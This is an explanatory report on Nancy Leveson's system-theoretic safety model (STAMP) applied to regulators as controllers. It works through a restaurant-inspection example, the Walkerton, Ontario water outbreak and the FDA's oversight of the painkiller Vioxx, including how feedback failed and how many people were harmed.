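# Regulators as Safety Controllers: System-Theoretic Studies of Drug, Spaceflight, Offshore Oil and Financial Oversight, and What Carries Over to AI

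## How a regulator can be modeled as a controller

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a model of how accidents happen in the early 2000s, called Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). STAMP treats safety as a control problem. People, machines and organizations try to keep a dangerous activity within limits, and losses happen when their control is inadequate, whether or not a part breaks. A government agency that regulates an industry also tries to keep the industry's activity within limits, so STAMP can model it as a controller, as it does an autopilot or a plant manager. Leveson, her students and her colleagues have used STAMP to study a Canadian water supply, the US drug safety system after the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, NASA's safety organization after the loss of the space shuttle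 Columbia, and financial supervision before the crisis of 2008.

Engineers took up system theory after the Second World War for missile and early-warning systems whose parts interacted too closely to be studied separately. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls becoming discouraged around 2000 because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the problem was the assumptions behind the analyses.

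### Why a chain of events leaves things out

People usually explain an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts the tank, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can then prevent the accident by breaking the chain, with a thicker wall or a barrier around the tank, and estimate the risk by combining the probabilities of the separate failures. This works well enough when the parts fail independently and behave in the assembled system as they did when tested separately.

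A search for a failed part would find nothing in a loss like that of the Mars Polar Lander, because every component operated as specified. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody wrote them into the software requirements. The software therefore registered a landing and shut off the descent engines forty meters above the ground.

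Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the interactions among parts and that no part has by itself. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), an MIT master's thesis that Leveson supervised, compares it to the stability of a bicycle, which nobody can find by examining the tires, the handlebars or the rider separately. Air traffic is an example closer to regulation. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft would arrive at Heathrow at five in the afternoon. Keeping them apart requires a controller that acts on all of them, even if this makes an individual airline's schedule worse. Leveson and Thomas count government regulation among such controls, along with insurance, the courts and culture.

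The second problem with chains, which matters more for the study of regulators, is that somebody has to choose where they begin. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, points out that this choice is subjective for anything earlier than the physical events right before a loss. After the release of toxic gas at Bhopal in India, Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. In her reading, a long series of decisions had already brought the plant to a point where almost any slight error would have caused a disaster. An investigator who starts the chain at the pipe has no reason to ask what the authorities were doing in the years before.

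STAMP keeps component failures in the picture. They are one of the ways in which a limit can go unenforced.

### Building one loop

An invented city agency that inspects restaurants can serve as an example. The analysis starts with the loss to be avoided, which is diners falling ill or dying. It then identifies the hazard, which Leveson and Thomas define as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Here the hazard is that restaurants serve contaminated food. A contaminated meal may kill a frail diner but leave a healthy one unaffected. The practical reason for separating hazard from loss is that the agency can influence kitchens but not the frailty of diners.

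The safety constraint is the negation of the hazard, the condition that must hold to prevent it. Here, the constraint is that restaurants must not serve contaminated food. A second constraint is that if contaminated food does reach the public, someone must detect it and limit the harm.

The controller is whoever is responsible for enforcing the constraint, in this case the inspectorate. Its control actions are the things it can do to a restaurant, such as granting a license, ordering a repair or closing it. The controlled process is the buying, storing and cooking of food in the kitchens. Feedback is the information the inspectorate gets from inspection visits, laboratory swabs, complaints and hospital reports of food poisoning.

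That leaves the process model, which is what the controller believes about the thing it controls. Thomas (2018), in teaching slides on the method, divides it into the current state of the process, how that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among its variables. The inspectorate's process model covers which kitchens are clean today, how quickly chicken spoils when a refrigerator fails, and how long food can safely be kept at a given temperature. The control algorithm is the rule that turns these beliefs into a decision, such as "close after two failed swabs".

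Much of the later analysis depends on the process model. Leveson draws on a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, which holds that an effective controller must contain a model of what it controls. Such a model can range from one or two variables for a thermostat to a great many for air traffic control. A kitchen inspectorate relies on its files, so if its last visit was fourteen months ago, it is acting on the kitchen's condition at that time.

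Harrington, following Leveson, lists four conditions that a controller must meet to succeed:

- **Goal:** it knows what state it wants the process to be in.
- **Action:** it has the means to move the process there.
- **Observability:** it can see what the process is actually doing, in time to respond.
- **Model:** it understands the process well enough to predict what its own actions will do.

Observability depends partly on timing, which is easy to overlook. An annual inspection may be enough to catch a cracked floor, but it is no help when a refrigerator breaks down in July.

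### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Whether a control action is unsafe depends on the circumstances, just as the decision to close a restaurant or leave it open is right or wrong depending on the state of the kitchen. A proper description of an unsafe control action therefore names the controller, the action and the circumstances. There are four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind | What the restaurant inspectorate does |
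|---|---|
| The action is missing | Leaves a kitchen open when swabs show salmonella |
| The action is wrong | Licenses a kitchen that has no working refrigerator |
| The action is mistimed | Closes the kitchen three weeks after the laboratory result |
| The action stops too soon or continues too long | Lifts a closure order while sewage is still leaking into the storeroom; or keeps a restaurant on a light inspection schedule for years after the chef who earned it has left |

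The analyst then asks how each could happen. Suppose the contaminated kitchen stays open. The laboratory may have sent its result only to the owner. The inspector may have received the result but taken it for a false alarm, or the rules may have required a second swab. Or the inspectorate may have ordered the kitchen closed and the owner kept serving through the back door, in which case the decision was sound but its execution failed. Each of these causes calls for a different repair, and an investigator who concludes only that "the inspector was negligent" has not identified any of them.

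### Loops above loops

A legislature controls the inspectorate in turn, giving it a statute and a budget and receiving annual reports, audits and complaints. Below the inspectorate, a restaurant company controls its managers through training and bonuses, a manager controls the cooks, and a cook controls the temperature of the soup. In this arrangement, called the safety control structure, constraints pass down from each level to the next and feedback passes up. Each body in the middle controls those below it and is also part of the controlled process for those above.

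Leveson gives three ways for control to fail between levels: the upper level never sets the constraint, sets it but doesn't communicate it properly, or sets it but the level below does not enforce it. Feedback between levels can also fail. The legislature's beliefs about kitchens come from the inspectorate's annual report, which draws on inspectors' notes, which draw partly on temperature logs that the restaurants fill in themselves. An error in those logs can therefore reach the legislature.

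Some problems arise only when there are two controllers. If a health department and an inspectorate share responsibility for the same kitchen, each can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with any problems. Other problems arise when one part of the structure changes and the rest does not adapt, which Leveson describes with a borrowed term, asynchronous evolution. One of her examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software, which tracks the rocket's motion. A control can also become inadequate when its surroundings change, because the safety analysis behind it rested on assumptions that no longer hold. The analysis for pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began to implant it in children. An inspectorate with rules written for dining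 rooms has the same problem once kitchens start to sell only by delivery.

### Looking ahead with STPA and looking back with CAST

Analysts apply the model through two procedures. The first, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is used to find hazards before a loss occurs. The restaurant example has already covered most of its steps. The analyst defines the losses, hazards and constraints; draws the control structure; asks when each control action would be unsafe; and works out the scenarios that could produce the unsafe actions. For the first step, Leveson and Thomas advise that more than seven to ten system-level hazards is usually too much detail, and that a hazard should not include the word "unsafe", because the analysis is meant to define what unsafe means. Analysts can apply STPA to an agency that does not exist yet, so they can criticize a proposed reform before anyone enacts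 it.

Causal Analysis based on STAMP, or CAST, is for a loss that has happened. The order of work in Leveson's book is roughly this:

1. Set out the events immediately before the loss.
2. Define the system, the hazard and the constraint that the accident violated.
3. Document the safety control structure.
4. Analyze the physical process and its controls.
5. Move up through the higher levels, one controller at a time.
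6. Examine coordination and communication among the controllers.
7. Trace how the structure changed and moved toward higher risk.
8. Generate recommendations.

CAST still starts from a chain of events. Regulators enter at the fifth step, for which MIT's teaching notes on CAST, published through MIT OpenCourseWare, list what to record about every controller: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions that occurred, the reasons for them in its situation, and the flaws in its process model. Recording the reasons guards against hindsight. Leveson thinks most decisions are sound by the local criteria, budgets and deadlines of the people who make them. An analysis that doesn't explain why a bad decision looked sensible will do little to help the next person in that job.

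Researchers outside MIT also use CAST. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a paper in *Safety Science*, lists STAMP with CAST among four systems methods that accident researchers have used widely since the turn of the century.

### What system dynamics adds

A control structure diagram shows who controls whom at one moment. A series of these diagrams can show that an arrow present in 1990 was gone in 2000, but not why. Leveson explains such changes using system dynamics, a simulation method that Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. It represents a system as quantities that build up or drain away, connected by loops of cause and effect.

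A reinforcing loop amplifies change. In the simplest version, a quantity $x$ grows exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its size, $dx/dt = kx$. A balancing loop counteracts change. It compares $x$ with a target $x^*$ and closes the gap at a rate proportional to the gap, $dx/dt = k(x^* - x)$, so $x$ settles at the target.

Delay can disrupt this correction. If the controller acts on the state of the process some time $\tau$ ago, it corrects a gap that may no longer exist: $dx/dt = k(x^* - x(t-\tau))$. With a gentle response (small $k$) or a short delay, $x$ still settles. As $k\tau$ grows, $x$ begins to overshoot, and once $k\tau$ passes $\pi/2$, the swings get larger every time. Leveson's example is a ship, which responds late to the rudder, so the helmsman is tempted to steer too hard.

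Public oversight works the same way in her model. Less oversight leads to more accidents, accidents turn the public against deregulation, and oversight recovers. This balancing loop would protect people if the feedback were prompt. But when an inspectorate loses half its staff, nothing happens for several years. The lack of outbreaks looks like proof that the inspectors were unnecessary, so the cuts continue. A reinforcing loop can operate at the same time. With less monitoring, those in charge hear of fewer problems, think the system is safer than it is, and feel free to monitor it less. Nobody can measure "political pressure" the way they measure a ship's heading, so the numbers in such a model are less precise than its equations suggest, though the argument about which way each effect runs does not depend on them.

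### Walkerton

In May 2000, drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of fewer than 5,000 people, made about 2,300 people ill and killed seven. *Applying STAMP in Accident Analysis* (Leveson, Daouk et al., 2003) used the outbreak for one of the earliest STAMP studies of a public regulator.

A farm had spread manure near one of the town's wells, Well 5, and unusually heavy rain carried bacteria into the well. The local utility's foreman checked the well without measuring its chlorine. On May 17 a private laboratory told the general manager, Stan Koebel, that samples had tested positive for *E. coli*. When health officials repeatedly asked him about the water, he told them it was fine. He was hiding that he had run a different well without a chlorinator, which had nothing to do with the contamination. The local health unit told residents to boil their water on May 21, but only about half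 of them learned of the warning that day. At the official inquiry, Ontario's government argued that Koebel and his utility were solely responsible.

Leveson and colleagues start from the constraint that the public must not be exposed to contaminated water, and work up to the provincial Ministry of the Environment. The ministry approved Well 5 in 1979 without setting any operating conditions, although it knew that surface water could get in. By 1992 it was routinely attaching such conditions to new approvals, but it did not try to revisit the old ones. In 1994, six years before anyone fell ill, the province added continuous monitoring to its guidelines for wells of this type, but again nobody reviewed the existing wells. These omissions are missing control actions. The researchers judge that automatic monitors with shutoff valves would have prevented the deaths.

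The ministry then began to receive less feedback. A new provincial government, elected in 1995 on a program of less regulation, deepened budget cuts that had already begun. The ministry lost 42 percent of its budget, and 900 of the 2,400 people who monitored, tested, inspected and enforced lost their jobs. In 1996 the province closed the government laboratories that had tested municipal water. Those laboratories had followed a guideline to report bad results to the ministry and the local medical officer. No law required the private laboratories that replaced them to do the same. The one Walkerton was using in May 2000 had never heard of the guideline and treated results as confidential to the client, so it sent its May 17 warning to Koebel, the one person with a motive to hide it.

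Process models were wrong at every level. Koebel and his staff often drank the untreated water themselves. Several environmental officers in the ministry's local office did not know that *E. coli* could kill. A 1998 inspection found *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine, and the report went to the ministry, the utility's commissioners, the mayor and the public health inspector. The ministry, short of staff, scheduled no return visit. The commissioners took Koebel's word that he would fix the problems, the mayor assumed the utility would deal with them, and the health inspector assumed the ministry would and filed the report.

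Lost feedback does not fully explain the failure at Walkerton. Between January and April 2000, the town's laboratory at the time found signs of surface water in the supply and notified the ministry five times. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurances, and did not inform the medical officer, although the law required it to. In January, the ministry's own staff had also warned the government that nobody was reliably monitoring small towns' water. A better channel would have helped in May, but it would not have been enough in March, because the controllers were already receiving information and not acting on it.

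The facts come almost entirely from the official inquiry, with some from a magazine article by a local farmer, so the study's contribution is how it arranges known material. The researchers draw the loops and reason from them, but leave testing the system dynamics by simulation to later work. The arrangement does yield a list of repairs that firing Koebel would not have supplied. A year later, Leveson returned to Ontario to design a water safety structure from scratch. Her structure had the laboratories report directly to the ministry as well as to the utility, so that a manager under pressure could no longer keep a bad result from the people who needed it.

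### When the controlled party can push back

The largest difference between a regulator and the controllers for which engineers first developed control theory, such as thermostats, is that a regulated industry can lobby its regulator.

Suppose the city's restaurants organize. They may persuade the legislature to add "supporting local business" to the inspectorate's duties, which makes its goal less clear, or to require a court order before any closure, which weakens its means of action. Restaurants already supply much of the feedback, since they keep the temperature logs, and they may also win a rule that inspectors must announce their visits. If they can offer an experienced inspector twice her salary, the inspectorate loses part of its process model when she leaves and has to rely more on what restaurants tell it. Even if she stays, the prospect of such a job may be enough to make her soften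 a report.

Many agencies also take money openly, by charging fees to those they license. A fee can strengthen control by paying for inspectors whom the legislature would never have funded. The effect depends on who sets the amount and what conditions are attached to it. If the restaurants renegotiate the fee every few years and ask for faster licensing in return, they gain a control action over their controller, and the inspectorate has a reason to keep them content.

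In a diagram, all of this appears as arrows from the controlled party to the controller that carry influence where the designer expected information. In the Ontario model, pressure to cut budgets and red tape is an exogenous variable, set outside the model. When the industry applies that pressure, the variable becomes part of a reinforcing loop in which looser rules raise profits, profits pay for more lobbying, and lobbying loosens the rules further. The slow balancing loop, in which an outbreak brings public anger and stricter inspection, works against this but begins only after people have been hurt.

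An analyst who proposes a new feedback channel has to ask who would want to remove it and whether they could. Ontario's government laboratories reported bad results directly to the ministry and the medical officer, much as Leveson's redesign proposes, but that channel ended when the province closed the laboratories.

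## Who controlled what in US drug safety when Vioxx was sold

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold in the United States, mainly for osteoarthritis, from May 1999 until 30 September 2004. Merck withdrew it after a trial showed that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. By then some 20 million people had reportedly taken it. In a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP*, Couturier (2010) asked how US drug safety controls had let a dangerous drug stay on sale for more than five years. Leveson, Couturier and colleagues later presented the analysis in a shorter paper, *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*.

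The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs may be sold in the United States, had plenty of feedback about Vioxx, unlike Ontario's environment ministry, which had lost much of its feedback before the Walkerton outbreak. An FDA reviewer raised the possibility of heart trouble when the agency approved the drug. In June 2000, more than four years before the drug's withdrawal, Merck sent the agency trial results showing a marked excess of heart attacks.

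### A choice between two risks

The goal that Leveson and colleagues set for the system is to supply safe and effective drugs that improve the long-term health of the American people. They name two losses: a drug harms the patient who takes it, or a patient goes without a treatment he or she needs. Three hazards lead to these losses:

1. An unsafe drug reaches the public. Its label may misstate the conditions for safe use, or nobody may respond properly when an approved drug turns out to be dangerous. Clinical trials that put their participants at unacceptable risk belong here too.
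2. People take drugs unsafely. A doctor prescribes the wrong drug, a pharmacist hands over the wrong one, or a patient takes a bad combination or dose.
3. Patients don't get an effective treatment they need. Perhaps nobody develops it, or it comes late or costs too much, or the FDA refuses it or the manufacturer withdraws it.

The third hazard sets drugs apart from most of what safety engineers work on. A missile that stays in its silo is usually safe, so engineers can concentrate on preventing an accidental launch. The FDA has no comparable safe option, because patients who need a drug may get sicker or die if the agency refuses to approve it. Leveson and colleagues call this a risk/risk situation. The regulator can err in either direction with every action it has. It can approve a drug too early or too late, and force one off the market too slowly or too readily.

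Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx belonged to a new class, the COX-2 inhibitors, that companies hoped would relieve the same pain without harming the stomach. Nobody claimed that it relieved pain better. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005) records a hearing on 18 November 2004 at which Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford physician, described the tradeoff as five times the heart attacks in exchange for half the stomach complications. He added that patients could get the same pain relief and the same safety by taking an older painkiller with a stomach-protecting drug.

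The first hazard contains the word "unsafe", which Leveson and Thomas advise against. The Vioxx paper suggests that in medicine "safe" might mean an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. But Merck, the FDA and their critics disagreed for years about that balance, so none of them could have told from the hazard's wording whether it had occurred.

### The controllers and what they believed

Leveson and colleagues place Congress near the top of their control structure. Congress writes the FDA's mandate, sets its budget and questions its officials, while industry and patient groups lobby Congress. The FDA, one level below, was short of senior leaders by the time Vioxx failed. It had only an acting commissioner at the time of the hearing, and the director's post in its surveillance office had been vacant for more than a year.

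In the FDA's drug center, the Office of New Drugs reviewed applications for approval and, once a drug was on sale, decided whether to seek a label change or a recall. The Office of Drug Safety, later the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, studied the harm that drugs did in use, but it could only advise. David Graham, that office's associate director for science, called this arrangement an inherent conflict of interest in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). He said that the people who had declared a drug safe would have to admit that it wasn't, and that they usually reacted with denial. He also thought that the drug center treated the industry as its client.

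Graham also objected to the rule the Office of New Drugs used to turn evidence into decisions, its control algorithm in STAMP's terms. A company normally has to show with 95 percent certainty that its drug works, which protects patients from useless drugs. He argued that applying the same standard to harm protects the drug instead, because the drug counts as safe until somebody shows with 95 percent certainty that it is not. He compared this to leaving the umbrella at home when the forecast is an 80 percent chance of rain.

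The comparison is loose. A result passes the 95 percent test if a harmless drug would produce one at least as extreme by chance less than 5 percent of the time, which is different from a 95 percent probability that the drug is harmful. Graham is still right about who bears the burden of proof, but a lower standard for proving harm would also push more worthwhile drugs off the market, which is the third hazard.

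His picture of an office that cared only about approvals is harder to accept in full. The National Academies cite an internal count in which the Office of New Drugs spent 51 percent of its scientific and technical effort on safety-related work. But in a late 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, reported in Government Executive's *Bitter Pill* (2005), 18 percent of drug center staff said they had been pressured to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite safety concerns.

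The surveillance office got much of its feedback from the Adverse Event Reporting System, a database of reports about patients who suffered harm while taking a drug. Such reports can expose a rare and distinctive injury, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller when a patient has one. FDA scientists could not rely on these reports to establish the link between Vioxx and heart attacks and turned instead to the medical records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organization.

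The FDA also consults advisory committees of outside experts, who review evidence and recommend what to do. Critics of the Vioxx decisions objected that some of these experts had direct financial ties to Merck.

Merck had to test Vioxx, label it correctly and report all adverse events to the FDA. It had these duties for a drug that brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11 percent of the company's revenue. Merck publicly defended the belief that Vioxx did not harm the heart. Leveson and colleagues point out that having to report every bad result gives a company a reason to avoid studies that might produce one.

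Researchers and journals supply the evidence that doctors are supposed to rely on. Leveson describes how Merck influenced this evidence with a trial called ADVANTAGE. Merck employees wrote the article about the trial, and its first author was not involved in the study until the company gave him the manuscript. Company documents that surfaced later suggest that Merck's marketing division conceived the trial to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx.

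Leveson and colleagues describe the prescribing doctor in the most detail. The doctor is supposed to weigh the risks of treating against the risks of not treating, follow the label, keep up with the evidence, watch the patient for side effects and report them. In practice the doctor is short of time, sees sales representatives often, and has patients who ask for a drug by name because they saw it on television. A doctor who gets information largely from the manufacturer may believe a drug is safer than it is. The unsafe control action is then to prescribe Vioxx to someone for whom the risk to the heart outweighs the benefit to the stomach. Patients control little except whether they take the pills as directed and tell the doctor about their symptoms. Insurers can refuse to pay for a drug, but the federal Medicare program alone spent more than $1 billion on Vioxx.

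### From approval to the first large trial

Merck applied for approval in November 1998. According to Singh, the company had already discussed a trade-off between stomach bleeding and heart attacks in a 1996 memo. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that Merck's early trials were short and small and excluded high-risk patients, which made it easy to find a benefit to the stomach but hard to find harm to the heart. Psaty also co-wrote the paper by Leveson and colleagues, so his testimony and their analysis are not fully independent.

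Graham cited study 090, a trial from before the approval in which there were nearly seven times as many heart attacks on low-dose Vioxx. Sandra Kweder, speaking for the FDA at the hearing, said the agency had examined the heart data "with a fine-toothed comb". Merck's database covered 5,000 patients, many of whom had taken the drug for longer than international standards required. But the FDA's medical officer wrote that the data were not enough to determine whether Vioxx increased heart problems and that a larger database was needed. The agency still approved the drug in May 1999.

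Senator John Breaux doubted that this was a fair criticism. He said that if companies had to test for every conceivable harm in advance, the FDA would probably never approve anything. Singh replied that this specific harm had been predicted from the drug's known biology, and that patients had other painkillers. His reply answers Breaux's general objection. It is also relevant to the third hazard, because delaying Vioxx by a year would have harmed patients much less than delaying the only treatment for a fatal disease.

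The larger database was to come from VIGOR, a trial Merck had begun in January 1999. It compared Vioxx with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis and followed them for eight months on average. The Vioxx patients took 50 milligrams a day, while most ordinary users took 12.5 or 25. Kweder explained that a high dose would give the best chance of detecting stomach bleeding.

Twenty of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks. If about half of the 8,000 patients took each drug, that is roughly 1 in 200, and the fivefold difference that witnesses gave at the hearing implies about 1 in 1,000 on naproxen. The journal article listed only seventeen of the twenty, which reduced the ratio from about five to about four. Merck argued that the other three happened after the trial ended and did not belong in the article. It had told the FDA about them in October 2000, which by Graham's dating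 was the month before the article came out, so the regulator had a fuller count than the doctors who read the journal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* later asked the article's authors for a correction, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck’s Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*.

Merck attributed the fivefold difference to naproxen, which it said had protected the heart much as aspirin does. Psaty checked this against the company's own early estimate that patients without an aspirin-like effect would have 33 percent more heart attacks. If naproxen protects as well as aspirin, its absence accounts for a factor of 1.33, which leaves a factor of $5/1.33 \approx 3.8$ due to Vioxx. Observational studies suggested that naproxen had only about half of aspirin's benefit, which would make the factor due to Vioxx even larger.

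### Twenty-two months to change a label

The path from these results to the label was slow:

- December 1999: the board monitoring patient safety in VIGOR has the results.
- March 2000: Merck completes the trial and announces its findings.
- June 2000: Merck gives the findings to the FDA.
- February 2001: an FDA advisory committee discusses them.
- September 2001: the FDA warns Merck to stop misleading doctors about the drug's effect on the heart.
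- April 2002: the label changes.

The FDA's warning letter shows that the agency disagreed with Merck's view of the drug. Psaty told the hearing that the agency had called Merck's claim of heart safety "simply incomprehensible". Yet the label, the FDA's main means of correcting what doctors believed, did not change for another seven months. The label change was a mistimed control action, and a lack of feedback cannot explain the delay.

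The new label was weak too. It put the heart risk under "Precautions" instead of "Warnings". Kweder replied that the distinction helped so little in practice that the FDA was about to merge the two sections. More tellingly, Graham pointed out that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx. He thought the FDA should have banned that dose.

Some doctors acted without instruction from the FDA. Psaty stopped considering Vioxx for his patients once the VIGOR results came out. The committee that chose drugs for Group Health Cooperative, a health care organization where he did much of his research, looked at the same results and decided it did not want its patients on the drug. Neither had to satisfy the Office of New Drugs or wait for Merck to agree. Acting was also easier for them, because they only had to choose another painkiller.

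Kweder defended the slower course on the grounds that VIGOR had tested 50 milligrams, and the FDA wanted to know whether the danger extended to the doses that most people took. Two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx for preventing Alzheimer's disease in elderly patients showed no sign of it. A three-month trial comparing a lower dose with naproxen in about 6,000 people with osteoarthritis, evidently ADVANTAGE, found very few heart problems. The FDA had reason to be uncertain, but three months is a short time to look for heart attacks. The missing control action was a demand for better feedback. Leveson notes that the FDA never ordered a placebo-controlled trial to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, and that nobody carried out the animal study of heart risk that the agency had recommended in April 2000.

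### The last two months

While Merck looked for new uses for the drug, Graham and Kaiser Permanente spent nearly three years studying its heart risks. His team examined the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 its main rival, Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx as with Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high with low-dose Vioxx. An observational study cannot rule out that the patients who got Vioxx differed from the others to begin with, but the high-dose figure is very close to the 3.8 that Psaty derived from a randomized trial.

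In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster advising doctors not to prescribe high doses of Vioxx. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to keep him from presenting it. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested a change in an email because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Graham said that at a meeting on 22 September, a manager in his own office called the study "a scientific rumor" and a director asked why he had studied the question when the label had already changed. Kweder told the senators that the poster's findings had not looked different from those of earlier studies, and that the FDA had continued to monitor the drug.

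If Graham's account is accurate, FDA officials assumed the label change had solved the problem and relied on that assumption instead of knowledge about the drug. Graham gave the committee copies of emails to support his claims about the pressure on him, but there is only his word for the remarks at the meeting.

Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days after that meeting. The evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to show that Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. Patients took either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, an ordinary dose, or a placebo. After eighteen months of treatment, those on Vioxx had nearly twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke, and Merck stopped the trial early. Because the comparison was with a placebo, nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen.

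Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company had acted within four days of learning of the result, News On 6 reported. That quick response is to Merck's credit, but the result was the last piece of evidence, and most of the criticism concerns the years before it. An outside review that Merck commissioned also concluded that its senior executives had not mishandled the drug's development, testing or marketing. Kweder argued that APPROVe's discovery resulted from the FDA's vigilance, because the agency had required long-term trials to address its concerns. Leveson describes the trial as an attempt to reach a larger market. Merck had designed it to count polyps, whether the trial served the FDA's requirement, Merck's marketing aims or both.

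### Every duty had an owner

With the control structure drawn, Couturier did a gap analysis, tracing each of the system's goals to the bodies responsible for it. The goals included testing drugs for safety in good time before approval, labeling them correctly, monitoring them once on sale, and restricting or removing those that prove unsafe. For each goal, he asked whether any body was responsible, whether several were, and whether those responsible could do the job.

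He found no obvious gap, since every goal had at least one party responsible for it. The FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all responsible for monitoring side effects. Having several parties responsible can help if they share what they know, but if each relies on the others to keep watch, a problem can go unnoticed for some time. This happened in Walkerton, where the mayor, the health inspector and the ministry all had the same bad inspection report.

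Leveson and colleagues describe this as a way shared monitoring can fail, without tying it to a particular event in the Vioxx case. The hearing record contains a close example. When asked about APPROVe, Graham said his office had not known about the trial, though he imagined the Office of New Drugs had. So the FDA's surveillance staff spent nearly three years using medical records to estimate a risk without knowing that a trial able to measure it was under way.

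Shared duties explain less of the delay after June 2000. By then the FDA, Merck and the advisory committee all had the VIGOR results, so none of them could think the problem had gone unnoticed. Couturier's last question, whether each owner of a duty could carry it out, explains more. The surveillance office was responsible for looking for harm but had no authority to act on it. The Office of New Drugs had more authority, but acting could call its own earlier judgment into question, and industry fees paid for part of its work. Merck could withdraw the drug at any time, but doing so would cost it billions. A chart that assigns every duty to somebody can look complete even when these problems exist, so Leveson and colleagues also examine the pressures on each controller. Congress gave the FDA more authority in 2007.

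Experts from drug companies, the industry's trade association, the FDA, medicine and universities reviewed the control structure, some individually and some in two group sessions. Their review is some evidence that the structure describes each party's duties correctly, but weaker evidence for the explanation of why people acted as they did, which depends largely on testimony and litigation documents.

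### How many people Vioxx harmed

Couturier writes in his abstract that Vioxx "killed an estimated 27,000 people" in the United States. Leveson, summarizing his work in her book, gives more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths and credits the figure to Graham. Her description is correct. In early November 2004 the FDA posted a report of the Kaiser study on its website, with an estimate of nearly 28,000 excess cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. Berman (2021) cites a Bloomberg News headline with the exact number, 27,785. Many of those people survived, so the abstract appears to count cases as deaths.

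Estimates of this kind come from a short formula. If people take a drug for a total of $N$ years, the rate of heart attacks without it is $r$ per year, and the drug multiplies the risk by $R$, then the number of extra heart attacks is

$$E = N \, r \, (R - 1).$$

The result is very sensitive to $R$. From a baseline of 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, a multiplier of 1.5 adds 5, a multiplier of 2 adds 10, and a multiplier of 5 adds 40.

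Graham called the figure of 28,000 extremely conservative. When he replaced the Kaiser multipliers with those from VIGOR and APPROVe, he got 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases. He added that 30 to 40 percent of these people had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated that this implied 26,000 to 55,600 deaths, and noted that Graham's superior at the FDA disputed his estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public* later gave only the upper end of that range, attributing to Graham an estimate of "as many as 55,000 premature deaths".

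| Estimate for the United States | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 27,785 | Excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Kaiser study, Vioxx against Celebrex |
| 88,000 to 139,000 | Excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Graham, with the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe |
| 26,000 to 55,600 | Deaths | 30 to 40 percent of the range above |
| Up to 160,000 | Heart attacks and strokes | Eric Topol of the Cleveland Clinic, as Graham cited him |

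The lowest of the death estimates happens to be close to 27,000, so the number in Couturier's abstract is not absurd as a count of deaths, but the Kaiser study's estimate included nonfatal cases. If the same 30 to 40 percent of the Kaiser cases were fatal, that study would imply roughly 8,000 to 11,000 deaths.

The higher range rests on two assumptions that the FDA's side had some reason to question. The first is that risk multipliers from trial patients also hold for the millions who took Vioxx in ordinary life. The second is that people who took it only briefly also faced extra risk. Kweder said the extra risk in APPROVe started after eighteen months. If that was true of everyone, the calculation should exclude people who took Vioxx for a few weeks after an injury. Singh disagreed, because the two groups in VIGOR began to diverge after about six weeks. However, VIGOR used at least twice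 the usual dose, so it cannot establish when the danger began for most people who took Vioxx.

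## How sales pressure and industry fees weakened drug warnings

Couturier studied the pressures that kept Vioxx on sale by building system dynamics models of two decisions that could have stopped the harm: a doctor's decision whether to prescribe the drug, and Merck's or the FDA's decision whether to recall it. Leveson and colleagues published simplified versions as diagrams, with arrows showing how each quantity raises or lowers others.

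### Why prescriptions grew faster than the bad news

The prescribing model contains a reinforcing loop in which prescriptions earn the manufacturer money, some of that money pays for marketing, and marketing leads to more prescriptions. A balancing loop counteracts it, because doctors see more side effects as more people take the drug, and they become less willing to prescribe it. In theory, use settles at a level where doctors prescribe the drug only when its benefits outweigh its risks.

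The balancing loop is slower because a side effect has to occur, a doctor has to suspect the drug, and somebody has to collect and publish the evidence. Doctors had written millions of Vioxx prescriptions before anyone acknowledged the first severe side effects, and more time passed between the discovery of serious harm and its publication.

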